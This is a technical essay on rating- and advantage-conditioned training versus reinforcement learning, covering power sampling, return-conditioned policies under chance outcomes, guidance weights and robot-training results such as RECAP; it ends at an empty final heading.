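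With enough attempts, a model can guess the right answer by luck, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems, those that a model solved less than 5% of the time. The base model solved 25 of them and gave at least one sound argument for 24. The RL version also solved 25 and gave at least one sound argument for 23. Coding results are even harder to explain by luck, because a program has to pass every test. The base model also gave high probability to the RL model's answers on two problems that the researchers examined, which suggests that RL favored answers the base model already tended to write.

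Imitation did better than RL on this measure. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, scored well above its base model at every number of attempts. Rated data doesn't have to come from the model being trained, so a conditioned model could gain new abilities in the same way. But this requires a stronger model to learn from, so it doesn't help a laboratory that wants to improve on the best existing model.

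#### Getting the gain without training

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, went further and tried to match RL without changing the model at all. Their method, power sampling, raises the base model's probability for each complete answer to the fourth power and rescales. This is the exponential tilt again, with the logarithm of the base model's own probability as the reward and $\beta = 1/3$:

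$$p(x)^4 = p(x)\,e^{3 \ln p(x)}.$$

The method uses no outside rating. It favours whatever the base model already finds likely.

Power sampling differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens the choice of each token separately. Suppose one answer begins with A and has a probability of 0.4, and three answers begin with B and have a probability of 0.2 each. Raising the first token's probabilities to the fourth power and renormalizing them gives B 84% of the time, because B is the more likely opening. Power sampling applies the same exponent to the probabilities of complete answers, which gives A 84% of the time because the most likely answer begins with A.

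There are too many possible answers to list, so Karan and Du approximate the distribution. Their program writes an answer in blocks. At each stage it picks a random point, rewrites everything after it, and accepts or rejects the new version based on how likely the two versions are. With ten rewrites per block, this takes about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary generation. They compared this method with GRPO trained on mathematics, and the scores below are for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

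| Method | MATH500 (mathematics) | HumanEval (coding) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| GRPO | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Power sampling came close to GRPO in mathematics and beat it in coding, which the GRPO model had not been trained on. It also kept more variety, and its lead over GRPO grew with the number of attempts. But lowering the temperature alone produced 19 of its 25 points of improvement on MATH500, so sampling a base model at full temperature is a poor measure of what it can do. *Power-SMC* (2026) reports a version that runs 7 to 40 times faster with comparable accuracy.

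Power sampling did much worse on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 120 problems from AIME, a competition for strong school mathematicians. RL had raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B from 10.0% to 19.3%. On the 2025 problems, power sampling scored 13.8%, about the same as always picking the most likely next token (13.3%) and well below RL (22.9%). It also left more answers unfinished or stuck in repetition. Likelihood is probably a poor guide to correctness when the base model is wrong nine times out of ten.

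Zhang, Lu and colleagues then looked for the source of RL's gain. They let the base model write, but used the RL model's choice whenever the two models disagreed about the most likely next token. This replaced about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Making the base model begin with the word "Alright", as the RL model usually did, recovered 35%. The mixed system also solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the RL model. So most of RL's gain came from a small number of token choices, and RL had removed some variety unnecessarily. A label at the start of a prompt can easily change the opening word, but more of the gain came from later choices, which depend on the problem.

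#### Evidence for new abilities

*ProRL* (2025) argues that prolonged RL can enable a model to solve problems that the base model fails even with extensive sampling. The artificial-language experiment gives cleaner evidence because the researchers knew exactly what the model had learned before RL. The base model got 1,024 attempts at each of 80 test problems and solved 17.5% of them, but none of the 32 in the two hardest groups. After RL, the model could reliably solve hard problems within 16 attempts. Valid shortcuts became common only after about 5,000 training steps and overtook single replacements at around 12,500, so a shorter run would have missed most of the change.

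A test of Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits gave a similar result. After RL, the model found valid short solutions within 16 attempts that the starting model rarely found in 1,024. The shortcuts also worked with new variables, and the model learned one kind that training had never required.

The evidence from agents is weaker than *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) suggests. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool. The hardest questions needed two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. Given 64 attempts at each of 100 such questions, the original model solved 77, the RL version 81, and a version trained to imitate expert searches 73. The RL version solved five questions that the original missed, and the original solved one that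 the RL version missed. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 22% of the time. The gap between RL and imitation is more convincing, because the RL version solved nine questions that the imitation version missed and the reverse happened only once. But this comparison doesn't test conditioning, because the imitation version learned from expert examples and not from its own rated attempts.

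Other work finds that much of the apparent gain from RL comes from answers the base model could already produce easily. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small Qwen model got wrong when it always chose the most likely token, but got right after RL. With normal sampling, the base model solved them 23.5% of the time, and it solved all 29 within 64 attempts. Short RL runs had mostly taught the model to lay out its answers properly. In a separate experiment, 2,000 further training steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, which the paper treats as a modest but real improvement in reasoning.

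These findings conflict less than they seem to, because improving existing skills can produce abilities that are new in practice. A model that gets each step right half the time completes the ten-step task about once in a thousand attempts. If training on easier problems raises its accuracy to 90% per step, it completes the whole task 35% of the time. With forty steps, the success rate rises from about one in a trillion to 1.5%, and no practical amount of sampling from the base model would have found that longer solution. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) makes this argument for RL in general. The argument holds only if the model already has some grasp of every step. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on basic skills transferred only weakly to harder tasks that also needed a skill the model had not learned.

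The same arithmetic applies to a conditioned model that learns from its own successes on easier problems and then tries harder ones. It doesn't apply to a single round of conditioning on a fixed set of attempts, which fits the small offline gain that Luo and colleagues found in mathematics. The artificial language would be a good way to test how far such a loop can go. A third model could train on every attempt, labelled as a success or failure, and then try the hard strings with the success label. If it levelled off like rejection fine-tuning, the way RL uses failures would be hard to replace. If it kept improving and stopped using the false shortcuts, fresh attempts would matter more than RL's update rule.

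## When the outcome depends partly on luck

Rating-conditioning suits finished text because writing the same tokens again always produces the same text. An agent that calls tools, deals with customers or drives a car can repeat its actions exactly and get a different result. Its best past attempts combine good decisions with good luck, and a model that imitates them can repeat only the decisions.

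### A gamble that looks like skill

Suppose an agent can take a safe action that always earns a reward of 60, or a gamble that earns 100 one time in ten and nothing otherwise. The gamble earns 10 on average. The training data contains 500 attempts at each.

| Past attempts | Number | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 500 | 60 |
| Gamble, won | 50 | 100 |
| Gamble, lost | 450 | 0 |

Every attempt that earned 100 used the gamble, so a model asked for 100 always gambles. It earns 10 on average, less than the average of 35 earned by the agents that produced the data. Collecting more attempts would not help, because every 100 would still come from a gamble. RL avoids the mistake because it maximises the average reward, which includes the nine losses as well as the one win.

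Collecting new attempts doesn't fix this problem either. The lucky gambles are exactly the top 5% of this data, so a model asked for top-5% results would gamble every time in the first round. If the new attempts replaced the old ones, the data would then no longer contain the safe action.

Chance also breaks the equality between conditioning and penalised RL. Suppose the user draws the requested return from the exponential tilt, which made the two methods identical for text. The policies are now

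$$\pi_{\text{cond}}(a) \propto p_0(a)\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta} \mid a\big], \qquad \pi_{\text{RL}}(a) \propto p_0(a)\,e^{\mathbb{E}[r \mid a]/\beta}.$$

The conditioned model and the ideal RL policy agree if each action has a fixed return. But in the example, with β at 10, the conditioned model gambles 85% of the time and the ideal RL policy gambles 0.7% of the time.

In the earlier example of two ways to write a proof, the risky method looked like a gamble because it could end in a 1 or a 5. But the model's own later tokens determined the score, so favouring that method was right. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) makes the same distinction. Adding a token to a text has only one possible result, whereas in an uncertain environment a policy that imitates successful attempts "cannot re-create the luck". If a rater's scores vary from day to day, text has some of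 the same problem.

### When asking for a return works

A user could ask for 60, and the model would take the safe action. But the user would need to know that 60 is the best reliable return, and even knowing the best reliable return isn't always enough. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes a task with three equally common actions. One always pays 1, and another sometimes pays 1 but loses 2.5 on average. A model asked for 1 picks the losing action a third of the time, so its average return is −0.17.

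They prove exactly when a perfectly trained model can get the requested return $z$ every time. For every sequence of situations and actions, the next situation $s_t$ must satisfy

$$p(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \ldots, a_{t-1}) = p(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \ldots, a_{t-1},\ \text{return} = z).$$

In words, the environment must behave the same way in the attempts that earned $z$ as it does in general. The gamble succeeds in 10% of all attempts but in 100% of the attempts that earned 100, so a request for 100 fails the test, while a request for 60 passes.

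Paster and colleagues tested this on a simplified version of the sliding-tile puzzle 2048, in which the agent wins by making a tile worth 128. At its best setting, a decision transformer won 57% of games. It did no better with all five million steps of data than with 5% of them. A conventional offline RL method won 70%.

The paper's own method, ESPER, won 81%. It sorts attempts into groups that reflect what the agent did but not how chance events turned out, then labels each attempt with its group's average return. In the gambling example, it would label every safe attempt 60 and every gamble 10, including the 50 gambles that won. ESPER needs a reasonably good model of the environment, and its training can be sensitive to the settings.

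Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, ask how much harm a small amount of chance can do. They prove that with unlimited data and a suitable requested return, the conditioned policy's average return falls short of the best possible by at most

$$\epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 3\right)H^2.$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1, and $\epsilon$ is the largest chance that a step turns out differently from usual. $\alpha$ is the share of past attempts that earned the requested return. Take a ten-step task in which one step in 10,000 turns out differently. If a tenth of past attempts earned the requested return, the shortfall is at most 0.13 out of a possible 10. If only one in a thousand did, the limit is about 10, which guarantees nothing. The limit grows because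 a rarer return is more likely to have come from an unusual outcome.

When luck plays no part, the shortfall is zero, but the data must still contain the requested return. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that the number of attempts needed can grow exponentially with the length of the task. In one of their simulations, a point moving around a plane gains reward in a central region and loses it in a surrounding ring. Random walks that reached the centre usually spent longer in the ring than in the centre, so the data contained few or no positive returns, and the return-conditioned models never learned to earn one.

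### Asking for success

Asking for success is safer in pass/fail tasks. Suppose one action succeeds 90% of the time but appears in only 10% of the data, while the other succeeds 10% of the time and appears in the remaining 90%. Each action then accounts for half of the successes, so a model asked for success chooses each half the time. It succeeds 50% of the time, far above the 18% success rate in the data. The best policy would succeed 90% of the time, and Brandfonbrener and colleagues use this kind of case to show that no requested return gets close to it.

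Russo proves that exact conditioning on success never lowers the success rate, however much chance is involved. The conditioned policy is

$$\pi_+(a \mid s) = \pi_0(a \mid s)\,\frac{Q(s,a)}{V(s)},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the policy that produced the data, $V(s)$ is its chance of success from situation $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is the chance if it first takes action $a$. The relative improvement is at least the square of the standard deviation of $Q$ divided by its mean. When actions differ little in their chance of success, the method therefore barely changes the policy. In Russo's example, two equally common actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. Conditioning raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%, although always choosing the better action would give 50.5%.

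The gambler's mistake was to treat a return of 100 as success. Asking for 100 raised the chance of earning 100 from 5% to 10%, but the average return fell from 35 to 10. Russo warns that setting a threshold on returns can improve results measured against the threshold while moving away from the real objective.

Russo also reduces bounded numerical rewards to the pass/fail case. One way is to mark each attempt "good" with a probability proportional to its return. In the example, 60% of safe attempts, all the winning gambles and none of the losing ones would get the label. A model asked for "good" would then take the safe action 86% of the time and average about 53, which is well above 35 but still short of 60. This method doesn't require estimating what each action is worth.

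Learning from failures can make conditioning less conservative. In *Learning from Failures*, Sarangi and Sinha (2026) add a term to success conditioning that makes successful actions more likely than failed ones by some margin. For tasks with a single decision, they prove that this does at least as well as success conditioning alone if the margin and the weight on successes are both large enough. The result doesn't extend to longer tasks in general, because they construct one where success conditioning alone does better whatever the settings.

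### Joining the good halves of different attempts

In Chen and colleagues' random walks, a model could combine the good parts of several attempts, but Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that combining attempts this way often fails. Suppose some attempts start at A, reach B half the time, and always take a wrong turn there. Others start at C, pass through B and reach the goal. The data contains every step of a route from A to the goal, but no attempt from A succeeded, so the data doesn't define what a model should do when asked for success from A.

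Dynamic programming, which many RL methods use, solves this by working backwards. It uses the attempts that started at C to learn that B is a good place to be, then gives credit to any step that leads to B. A return label describes only its own attempt, so it can't carry that information to other attempts.

Reading the whole history makes this harder. A model that sees only its current position might go right at B, because successful attempts did. A decision transformer also sees that it started at A, and no attempt with that history went right at B. In a simulation of this kind, the position-only model did almost as well as dynamic programming, while the decision transformer failed completely. The position-only model also failed once the data included added attempts that led away from the useful route. A language-model agent usually reads its whole history, so it resembles the decision transformer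 in this respect.

Dynamic programming can be unstable when the data covers few situations. With 25 human demonstrations of a pen-handling task, the decision transformer beat the two dynamic-programming methods, though both improved on a dataset of 5,000 expert demonstrations. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still lists luck and the joining of attempts as limits of return-conditioning.

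### Treating its own actions as evidence

A model that imitates people can also draw false conclusions from what it has just done. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows which box holds the prize always opens that one, so someone who watches the expert open box 1 can conclude that the prize is there.

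A model trained on the expert's choices learns the same inference. When it has to choose without knowing where the prize is, it picks a box at random. If it picks box 1, it then predicts with certainty that it will find the prize, though the true chance is still one half. The correct calculation treats the model's own choice as an intervention, which the notation $do(a)$ marks:

$$P(\text{prize in 1} \mid \text{expert opens 1}) = 1, \qquad P(\text{prize in 1} \mid do(\text{open 1})) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

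The error can grow over many steps. In another example from Ortega and colleagues, a model imitates a fairly skilled player of five slot machines. The player chooses the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. If the imitator tries machine 3 and treats that choice as the player's, the odds that machine 3 is the best rise sixfold against each alternative. A loss then cuts those odds to a third, which still leaves them twice as high as before the choice. The imitator becomes more confident in machine 3 after losing on it. In two of the three published runs, it settled on a wrong machine. When its choices were treated as interventions, it explored more and found the best one.

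The same thing could happen to a model trained on engineers' logs. Engineers restart a server when a colleague phones to say that it has crashed, and the phone call isn't in the log. The model might restart a healthy server and then take its own restart as evidence of a crash. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible when the model's observations reveal the hidden fact, as a status page would here. Otherwise, they propose letting the model act during training while an expert says at each step what the expert would have done, because recordings alone are not enough in general.

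Training on the model's own attempts removes this error, because its past actions never depended on a phone call it didn't receive. That helps RL and online rating-conditioning equally, but it doesn't remove the problem of luck. Ortega and colleagues point out that choosing a goal is itself an action, and that conditioning on the goal gives the model false information about hidden facts. Asking for 100 in the gambling example has the same effect as telling the model that the gamble will pay off.

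*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) describes a related failure. If a few experts and many novices attempt a difficult manoeuvre, most attempts end badly, so a model conditioned on success tends to avoid the manoeuvre, even if it could perform it as well as the experts.

### Agents that depend on tools and other people

An assistant that gets a vague request can guess what the customer means or ask a question first. Suppose a correct guess is rated 5, a wrong guess is rated 1, and asking is always rated 4 because it takes longer. If 60% of guesses are correct, guessing averages 3.4, which is lower than asking. An assistant asked for output rated 5 will still guess every time, because no conversation in which the assistant asked first was rated 5.

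The model can read tool results and replies once they arrive, and respond to them. But before they arrive, a request for top-rated output makes the model act as though the next search will find the right page and the next customer will agree.

Recent experiments on language agents are relevant to parts of this problem, although none used a rating-conditioned model. *Robotouille* (2025) tested an agent based on GPT-4o in a simulated kitchen. The agent's success rate dropped sharply when the researchers added a 33% chance that a cut ingredient would become uncut once. It succeeded mostly when the ingredient became uncut immediately, because it could then keep cutting. Current models are much stronger, but the result shows that good performance in a predictable environment may not carry over to an unpredictable one.

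Language models can also be misled by their own earlier text. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that a model makes more errors when its context contains its own past errors. Showing the model only its most recent turns helped, while prompting it to check its own work did not fully solve the problem. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), which builds on that work, found that the effect occurred regardless of model size, but that letting the model reason before answering removed it. The effect may occur because the model treats its mistakes as evidence of what kind of text it is continuing, much as Ortega's imitator treats its choice of box as evidence about the prize.

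Reasoning can introduce a similar error. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) studied an agent based on Qwen3-8B that moves files and must leave locked ones alone. When the reasoning supplied to the agent contradicted the history about whether a file was locked, the agent's next action depended strongly on the reasoning. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that an agent that relies on its own optimistic predictions may take actions whose preconditions don't hold, and recommends checking with the environment or a stronger model before acting.

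Some developers now relabel failed attempts as successes at a different task. In *AgentHER* (2026), a model reads what an agent achieved and writes a new request that the attempt would have satisfied. A second model checks that every claim in the request matches what happened. But that check doesn't establish that the same actions would work again. For example, if an agent fails to get a refund but happens to receive a voucher, its attempt could become a demonstration of how to get vouchers.

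*Improving Language Agents through BREW* (2025) used similar relabelling to build a store of advice for agents, and success rates rose on all its benchmarks. The paper also notes that an agent given the new request may not reproduce the original attempt. The method can evidently still be useful, but in tasks that depend more on chance, developers would want to run the new request several times before trusting the label.

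### Labelling each action by its advantage

The gambler's label was wrong because it described one result rather than the quality of the decision. A better label uses the advantage, which is how much better an action is on average than what the policy usually does in that situation:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s).$$

$Q(s,a)$ is now the average return after taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and then following the old policy. $V(s)$ is the old policy's average return from $s$. In the gambling example, $V$ is 35, so the advantage is +25 for the safe action and −25 for the gamble. A gamble that won 100 gets the same label as one that lost, and a model asked for a positive advantage always takes the safe action.

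Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, prove that this kind of conditioning can't make a policy worse on average. Let $\hat\pi$ be the old policy, and let $f$ be a bounded function that is never negative and never falls as the advantage rises. The new policy is

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\hat\pi(a \mid s)\,f(A(s,a))}{\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \hat\pi}[f(A(s,a))]}.$$

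The old policy's average advantage is zero by definition. The new policy's average advantage is

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[A] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \hat\pi}[f(A)\,A]}{\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \hat\pi}[f(A)]} \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \hat\pi}[A] = 0.$$

The inequality holds because $f$ gives high-advantage actions at least as much weight as low-advantage ones. The new policy's choice in each situation is therefore at least as good, on average, as the old policy's. The standard policy improvement theorem then implies that the new policy's total return is at least as high as the old policy's.

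Russo's guarantee applies to pass/fail tasks, where conditioning on success multiplies each action's probability by a quantity proportional to $V + A$, which rises with the advantage. When we condition on a return of 100 instead, the multiplier is proportional to the action's chance of earning exactly 100. That chance is zero for the safe action and 10% for the gamble. The safe action has the higher advantage, so the multiplier falls as the advantage rises, and the guarantee doesn't apply.

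For a single decision, choosing $f(A) = e^{A/\beta}$ gives the solution to RL with a KL penalty. In the gambling example with $\beta = 10$, the safe action becomes 148 times as likely as the gamble, as it does under the ideal RL policy. Conditioning therefore matches RL again once the luck is averaged out.

Advantages can also help combine parts of different attempts. A value function trained on every visit to B, including those that started at C, can assign a positive advantage to the step from A to B.

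### How guidance sharpens the condition

Conditioning on success often changes a policy too little. Guidance, a technique from image generation, makes the change larger without retraining. Developers train one network both with and without the label, usually by hiding the label in some of the examples. Frans and colleagues hide it 10% of the time. When the model acts, a program measures how much the label changes its output and multiplies that change by a weight $w$:

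$$\log \pi_w(a \mid s) = \log \hat\pi(a \mid s) + w\big[\log \hat\pi(a \mid s, \text{good}) - \log \hat\pi(a \mid s)\big] + \text{constant}.$$

By Bayes' rule, the term in brackets equals $\log p(\text{good} \mid s,a)$ plus something that doesn't depend on the action. The resulting policy is therefore

$$\pi_w(a \mid s) \propto \hat\pi(a \mid s)\;p(\text{good} \mid s,a)^w.$$

A weight of 0 amounts to imitating the data, and a weight of 1 to ordinary conditioning. Suppose two equally common actions succeed 60% and 40% of the time.

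| Guidance weight | Better action chosen | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 60% | 52.0% |
| 3 | 77% | 55.4% |
| 10 | 98% | 59.7% |

For a single decision like this, a weight of 3 has the same effect as three rounds of conditioning on success and retraining. With Russo's two nearly equal actions, it would take a weight of about 110 to choose the better one 90% of the time. Such a large weight would also magnify any error in what the network had learned about the label.

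Frans and colleagues applied guidance to diffusion policies, which start from a random action and refine it in steps. In their first set of experiments, they labelled an action good if its estimated advantage was zero or more. Their method had or tied for the highest average score on 13 of 17 simulated control tasks. The theory doesn't explain why changing the weight helped, because with exact labels $p(\text{good} \mid s,a)$ is always 0 or 1, and raising either to a power doesn't change it. A trained network's output can fall between 0 and 1, which may be why the weight mattered in practice.

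In a second set of experiments, the label was a goal to reach, and the method needed no value function. A weight of 3 gave a higher average success rate than ordinary goal-conditioning on 17 of 24 tasks and a lower one on three. In a giant maze, the success rate rose from 4% to 30%. In the two mazes with random teleporters, where luck matters most, one success rate rose from 24% to 35% and the other fell from 46% to 41%.

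The theorem guarantees only that guidance won't do worse than the old policy, and it assumes exact advantages and exact sampling. High weights sometimes reduced performance, probably because they moved the policy too far from its data. The robot system in *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025), which also conditions on an advantage label, avoids high weights because they can cause aggressive behaviour.

### The price of the repair

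To label an action by its advantage, a developer has to estimate what would have happened on average, but the data usually shows only what happened once. If the agent can return to the same situation, averaging even a few tries helps a lot. A single gamble beats the safe action's 60 in 10% of cases, while the average of four gambles beats it in only 0.4%. But an agent can't rerun a conversation with a real customer, and simulated continuations take a lot of compute, as they did in the GRPO experiment on partial answers.

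The usual alternative is a value function, a network that predicts the average return from each situation. Value functions are standard in RL, and PPO trains one alongside the policy. Frans and colleagues trained theirs with an existing RL algorithm. Their method replaces the step that turns value estimates into a policy, and they say it doesn't replace full RL. If the value estimates are wrong, the labels will be wrong too, and guidance will magnify the mistake.

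Researchers are developing similar tools for language agents. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) trains a critic (a value network) to predict the chance of success from each point in an attempt. *RELACE* (2026) instead gives the agent's own model the final outcome and measures how much that changes the probability of each action the agent took. After a lucky win, the model would assign the gamble twice its earlier probability, because every attempt that earned 100 used it. The method also scores unsuccessful attempts, whose losses would need to offset the win.

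## Policies that act in the world, and the evidence from robots

Steiner doubted that producing many on-distribution policies would be worth much in AI that acts in the world, where only one plan can run. Producing many such policies involves two separate properties, staying on-distribution and having variety. A robot that folds every shirt exactly as its teachers did stays on-distribution but has no variety. Robotics groups have since trained large models with a form of rating-conditioning, and there is now some evidence on both properties.

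### Uses for variety when only one plan runs

A robot can't learn a better method without trying it, so variety can matter during training even if the finished robot always works the same way. Kong, Qing and colleagues (2026) studied this in *ExToken* with a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They trained it with GRPO in simulation and used a video-recognition network to compare its attempts. The attempts became steadily more alike, and the success rate levelled off early. They also compared three training batches: 1,024 ordinary attempts, 512 ordinary attempts, and the 512 most varied out of 1,024. The varied 512 worked as well as all 1,024 and far better than the ordinary 512.

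Picking out the varied attempts saves no robot time, because the robot still has to make all 1,024. Kong and colleagues therefore tried to produce variety directly. They sorted human demonstrations into six groups by behaviour, gave each group its own token, and trained the model to act in the style of the token it received. During RL, a second network samples a token for each attempt and learns which tokens work from which starting positions. After training, it always picks the most promising token. With the same number of attempts, average success in simulation was 98.2% with the tokens and 96.8% without them. On four real tasks, the average gain was 6.25 percentage points, or only five extra successes in 80 trials.

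Fallback plans are another use, though they don't require random choices. If a robot's usual grasp fails on one cup in five, it will probably fail again on the same cup. A second grasp that works on half of those cups would cut the failures to one in ten. The robot needs to be able to do both grasps and to switch when the first one fails. An RL policy can learn to do this too, if its training includes enough cups that need the second grasp.

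People may also want the same job done in different ways, such as slowly with wine glasses and quickly with towels. A model trained with labels for speed can work at either speed on request, while a policy trained on one fixed reward learns a single compromise between speed and care.

Variety is most useful when someone reviews the plans before one is carried out. An agent could draft five plans for moving a company's database and let an engineer choose. If the model has collapsed, all five may contain the same mistake. The plans are only text until the engineer approves one, so Steiner's argument for varied text applies to them. A person can also review a robot's list of steps, but can't compare alternative motor commands 50 times a second.

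### How RECAP works

The robotics company Physical Intelligence uses a method called RECAP, short for "RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies". Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$*, describe the method and the model they trained with it. The model first learns from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many tasks and robots, then from demonstrations of one particular task. After that it goes through a loop:

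1. The robot attempts the task many times. A person marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and sometimes takes control to correct a mistake.
2. A value function trains on all the attempts so far and learns to predict how many steps remain until success.
3. A program uses these predictions to estimate the advantage of each recorded action. It adds the text "Advantage: positive" to the model's input if the advantage is above a threshold, and "Advantage: negative" otherwise.
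4. The model trains to imitate every action under its label. In use, it always gets the positive label.

The reward is −1 for every step and a large negative number for a failed attempt, so the value $V$ of a situation is roughly minus the number of steps left. During the loop, the estimated advantage is

$$A_t = \sum_{k=t}^{t+49} r_k + V(o_{t+50}) - V(o_t),$$

where $o_t$ is what the robot observes at step $t$. The robot takes 50 steps a second, so the formula looks one second ahead. Suppose the value function predicts 3,000 remaining steps when the robot reaches for a sleeve, and 2,900 a second later. The advantage is −50 − 2,900 + 3,000, or +50, because one second of work did the job of two. If the robot fumbles and the prediction rises to 3,040, the advantage is −90.

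Looking only one second ahead removes most of the luck that would affect a label based on the whole attempt, because the value function averages over what might happen later. Some luck remains, since an action still gets a positive label if a sleeve happens to fall flat within that second. Human corrections always get the positive label, on the assumption that experts correct mistakes well.

The threshold determines whether the request is for a good rating or an excellent one, and it is set during training instead of at the time of use. Amin and colleagues usually set it so that about 40% of the robot's own attempts counted as positive. For simple T-shirts and shorts, where the demonstrations had produced a reliable but slow policy, they labelled only about 10% positive.

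### What RECAP achieved

The researchers measured the success rate and the throughput, which is the number of successes per hour. They compared these results with those of the same model after it had trained on demonstrations of the task but before it learned from its own attempts.

| Task | Time limit | Effect of the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Fold T-shirts and shorts | 200 seconds | Throughput up 50% after two rounds |
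| Fold varied laundry, tested on button-up shirts | 500 seconds | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
| Make a double espresso | 200 seconds | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
| Assemble, label and stack a factory box | 600 seconds | Throughput about doubled after two rounds |

The final success rate was above 90% on every task except the varied laundry. The robot also made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight. Each round needed little practice by the standards of language models. The T-shirt task used 300 attempts per round and no human corrections, and the box task used 600 attempts without corrections and 360 with them. Throughput on the boxes fell after the first round before rising in the second, so results from a single round can be misleading.

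Another test tried to remove one specific fault. The researchers laid a T-shirt out in a way that often led the earlier policy to fold it wrongly, and counted a fold as correct only if the collar was centred and facing up. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, again with no corrections, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. This matters for the choice between conditioning and RL because labels were enough to stop the robot from doing something its data contained many times, at least for a fault that the value function could detect.

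Amin and colleagues call their exploration "largely greedy". The robot finds new solutions only through the randomness in its own policy and through human corrections. If the policy lost that randomness early, later rounds would have less varied attempts to choose from, as happened in the simulation when the attempts became similar.

#### Staying close to recorded behaviour

Unfamiliar behaviour can be risky on a physical machine. *WCM* (2026), which tests RECAP on a robot arm, rules out training that relies on fresh attempts from the current policy because real data is scarce and attempts can damage the motors. *Learning to Fold* (2026), which describes a prizewinning entry in a robot competition, chooses RECAP and reweighting over PPO and GRPO for the related reason that conditioning and reweighting only make good actions more likely if the policy already produces them. The entrant calls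 the choice "a subjective bet" and credits the two methods with making a robot succeed cleanly on the first try, which is a different skill from recovering after a failure.

This protection is limited. If 40% of the actions recorded in a situation have the positive label, perfect conditioning can make each one at most 2.5 times as likely. These factors multiply over successive decisions, so a harmful sequence of ten could become about 9,500 times as likely. Familiar movements can also be dangerous in an unfamiliar situation, for example when somebody is standing where the arm normally swings. Strong guidance weakens the protection further by pushing the robot towards the edge of the movements it has learned.

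### The comparison with PPO

Amin and colleagues also compared RECAP with PPO and with advantage-weighted regression, which imitates all recorded actions but gives more weight to those with a high advantage. All three methods trained on the same attempts at folding T-shirts and shorts. RECAP had by far the highest throughput. The other two improved little, if at all, on the model trained with demonstrations. With advantage-weighted regression, the robot had a reasonable success rate but worked slowly.

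The attempts came from running RECAP. Amin and colleagues regard this as a slight advantage for the other methods, because the data was better than what those methods would have started with. That view is reasonable for advantage-weighted regression, which is designed for recorded data. But PPO normally learns from fresh attempts, and here it had to learn from old ones. The researchers restricted it to very small updates to keep training stable.

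PPO was at a second disadvantage because it needs the probability of a particular action to calculate each update, and the robot model gives no simple formula for that probability. The model generates movements by flow matching, which refines random numbers step by step as diffusion does. The researchers therefore used an approximation. Their result is good evidence that, on one task, labels get more out of a fixed set of robot attempts than this version of PPO does. We can't infer from it how well PPO could do if the robot made new attempts after every update.

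Policy-gradient RL can work on such models when practice attempts are easy to run. *Z-1* (Zioneer Robot Team, 2026) reports training a flow-matching model with GRPO on simulated household tasks. The method adds randomness to the refining steps so that the probabilities can be calculated. It also copies the simulator's state partway through an attempt, so that several attempts can continue from the same point. Average success across 24 tasks rose by 13.2 percentage points to 80.6%. The state of a real kitchen can't be copied this way, so the result doesn't settle which method is better for real robots.

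### Asking a robot for quality 5

Physical Intelligence's later model has labels much closer to the ratings Steiner had in mind. In *$\pi_{0.7}$*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) trained one general model on demonstrations of varying quality, failed attempts, attempts by earlier models, and videos of people. Its written input can include a line such as "Speed: 8000. Quality: 5. Mistake: false."

The speed label is the length of the whole attempt, rounded to the nearest 500 steps, so a label of 8,000 means about 160 seconds on a robot that takes 50 steps a second. People supply the other two labels by scoring the quality of each attempt from 1 to 5 and marking the segments in which the robot made a mistake, such as failing to grasp an object. During training, the program sometimes hides some or all of these labels so that the model can also work without them.

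In use, the model is always prompted with a quality of 5 and no mistakes. The requested length is the 15th percentile for the task, meaning that 15% of the recorded attempts were as short or shorter. This follows Steiner's advice to ask for a result that is high but still fairly common. Asking for the length of the shortest recorded attempt would leave the model with one example, which might have been short because the shirt happened to land flat. Some of that problem remains at the 15th percentile, because the speed label describes the whole attempt, including the effects of luck.

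#### What the labels contributed

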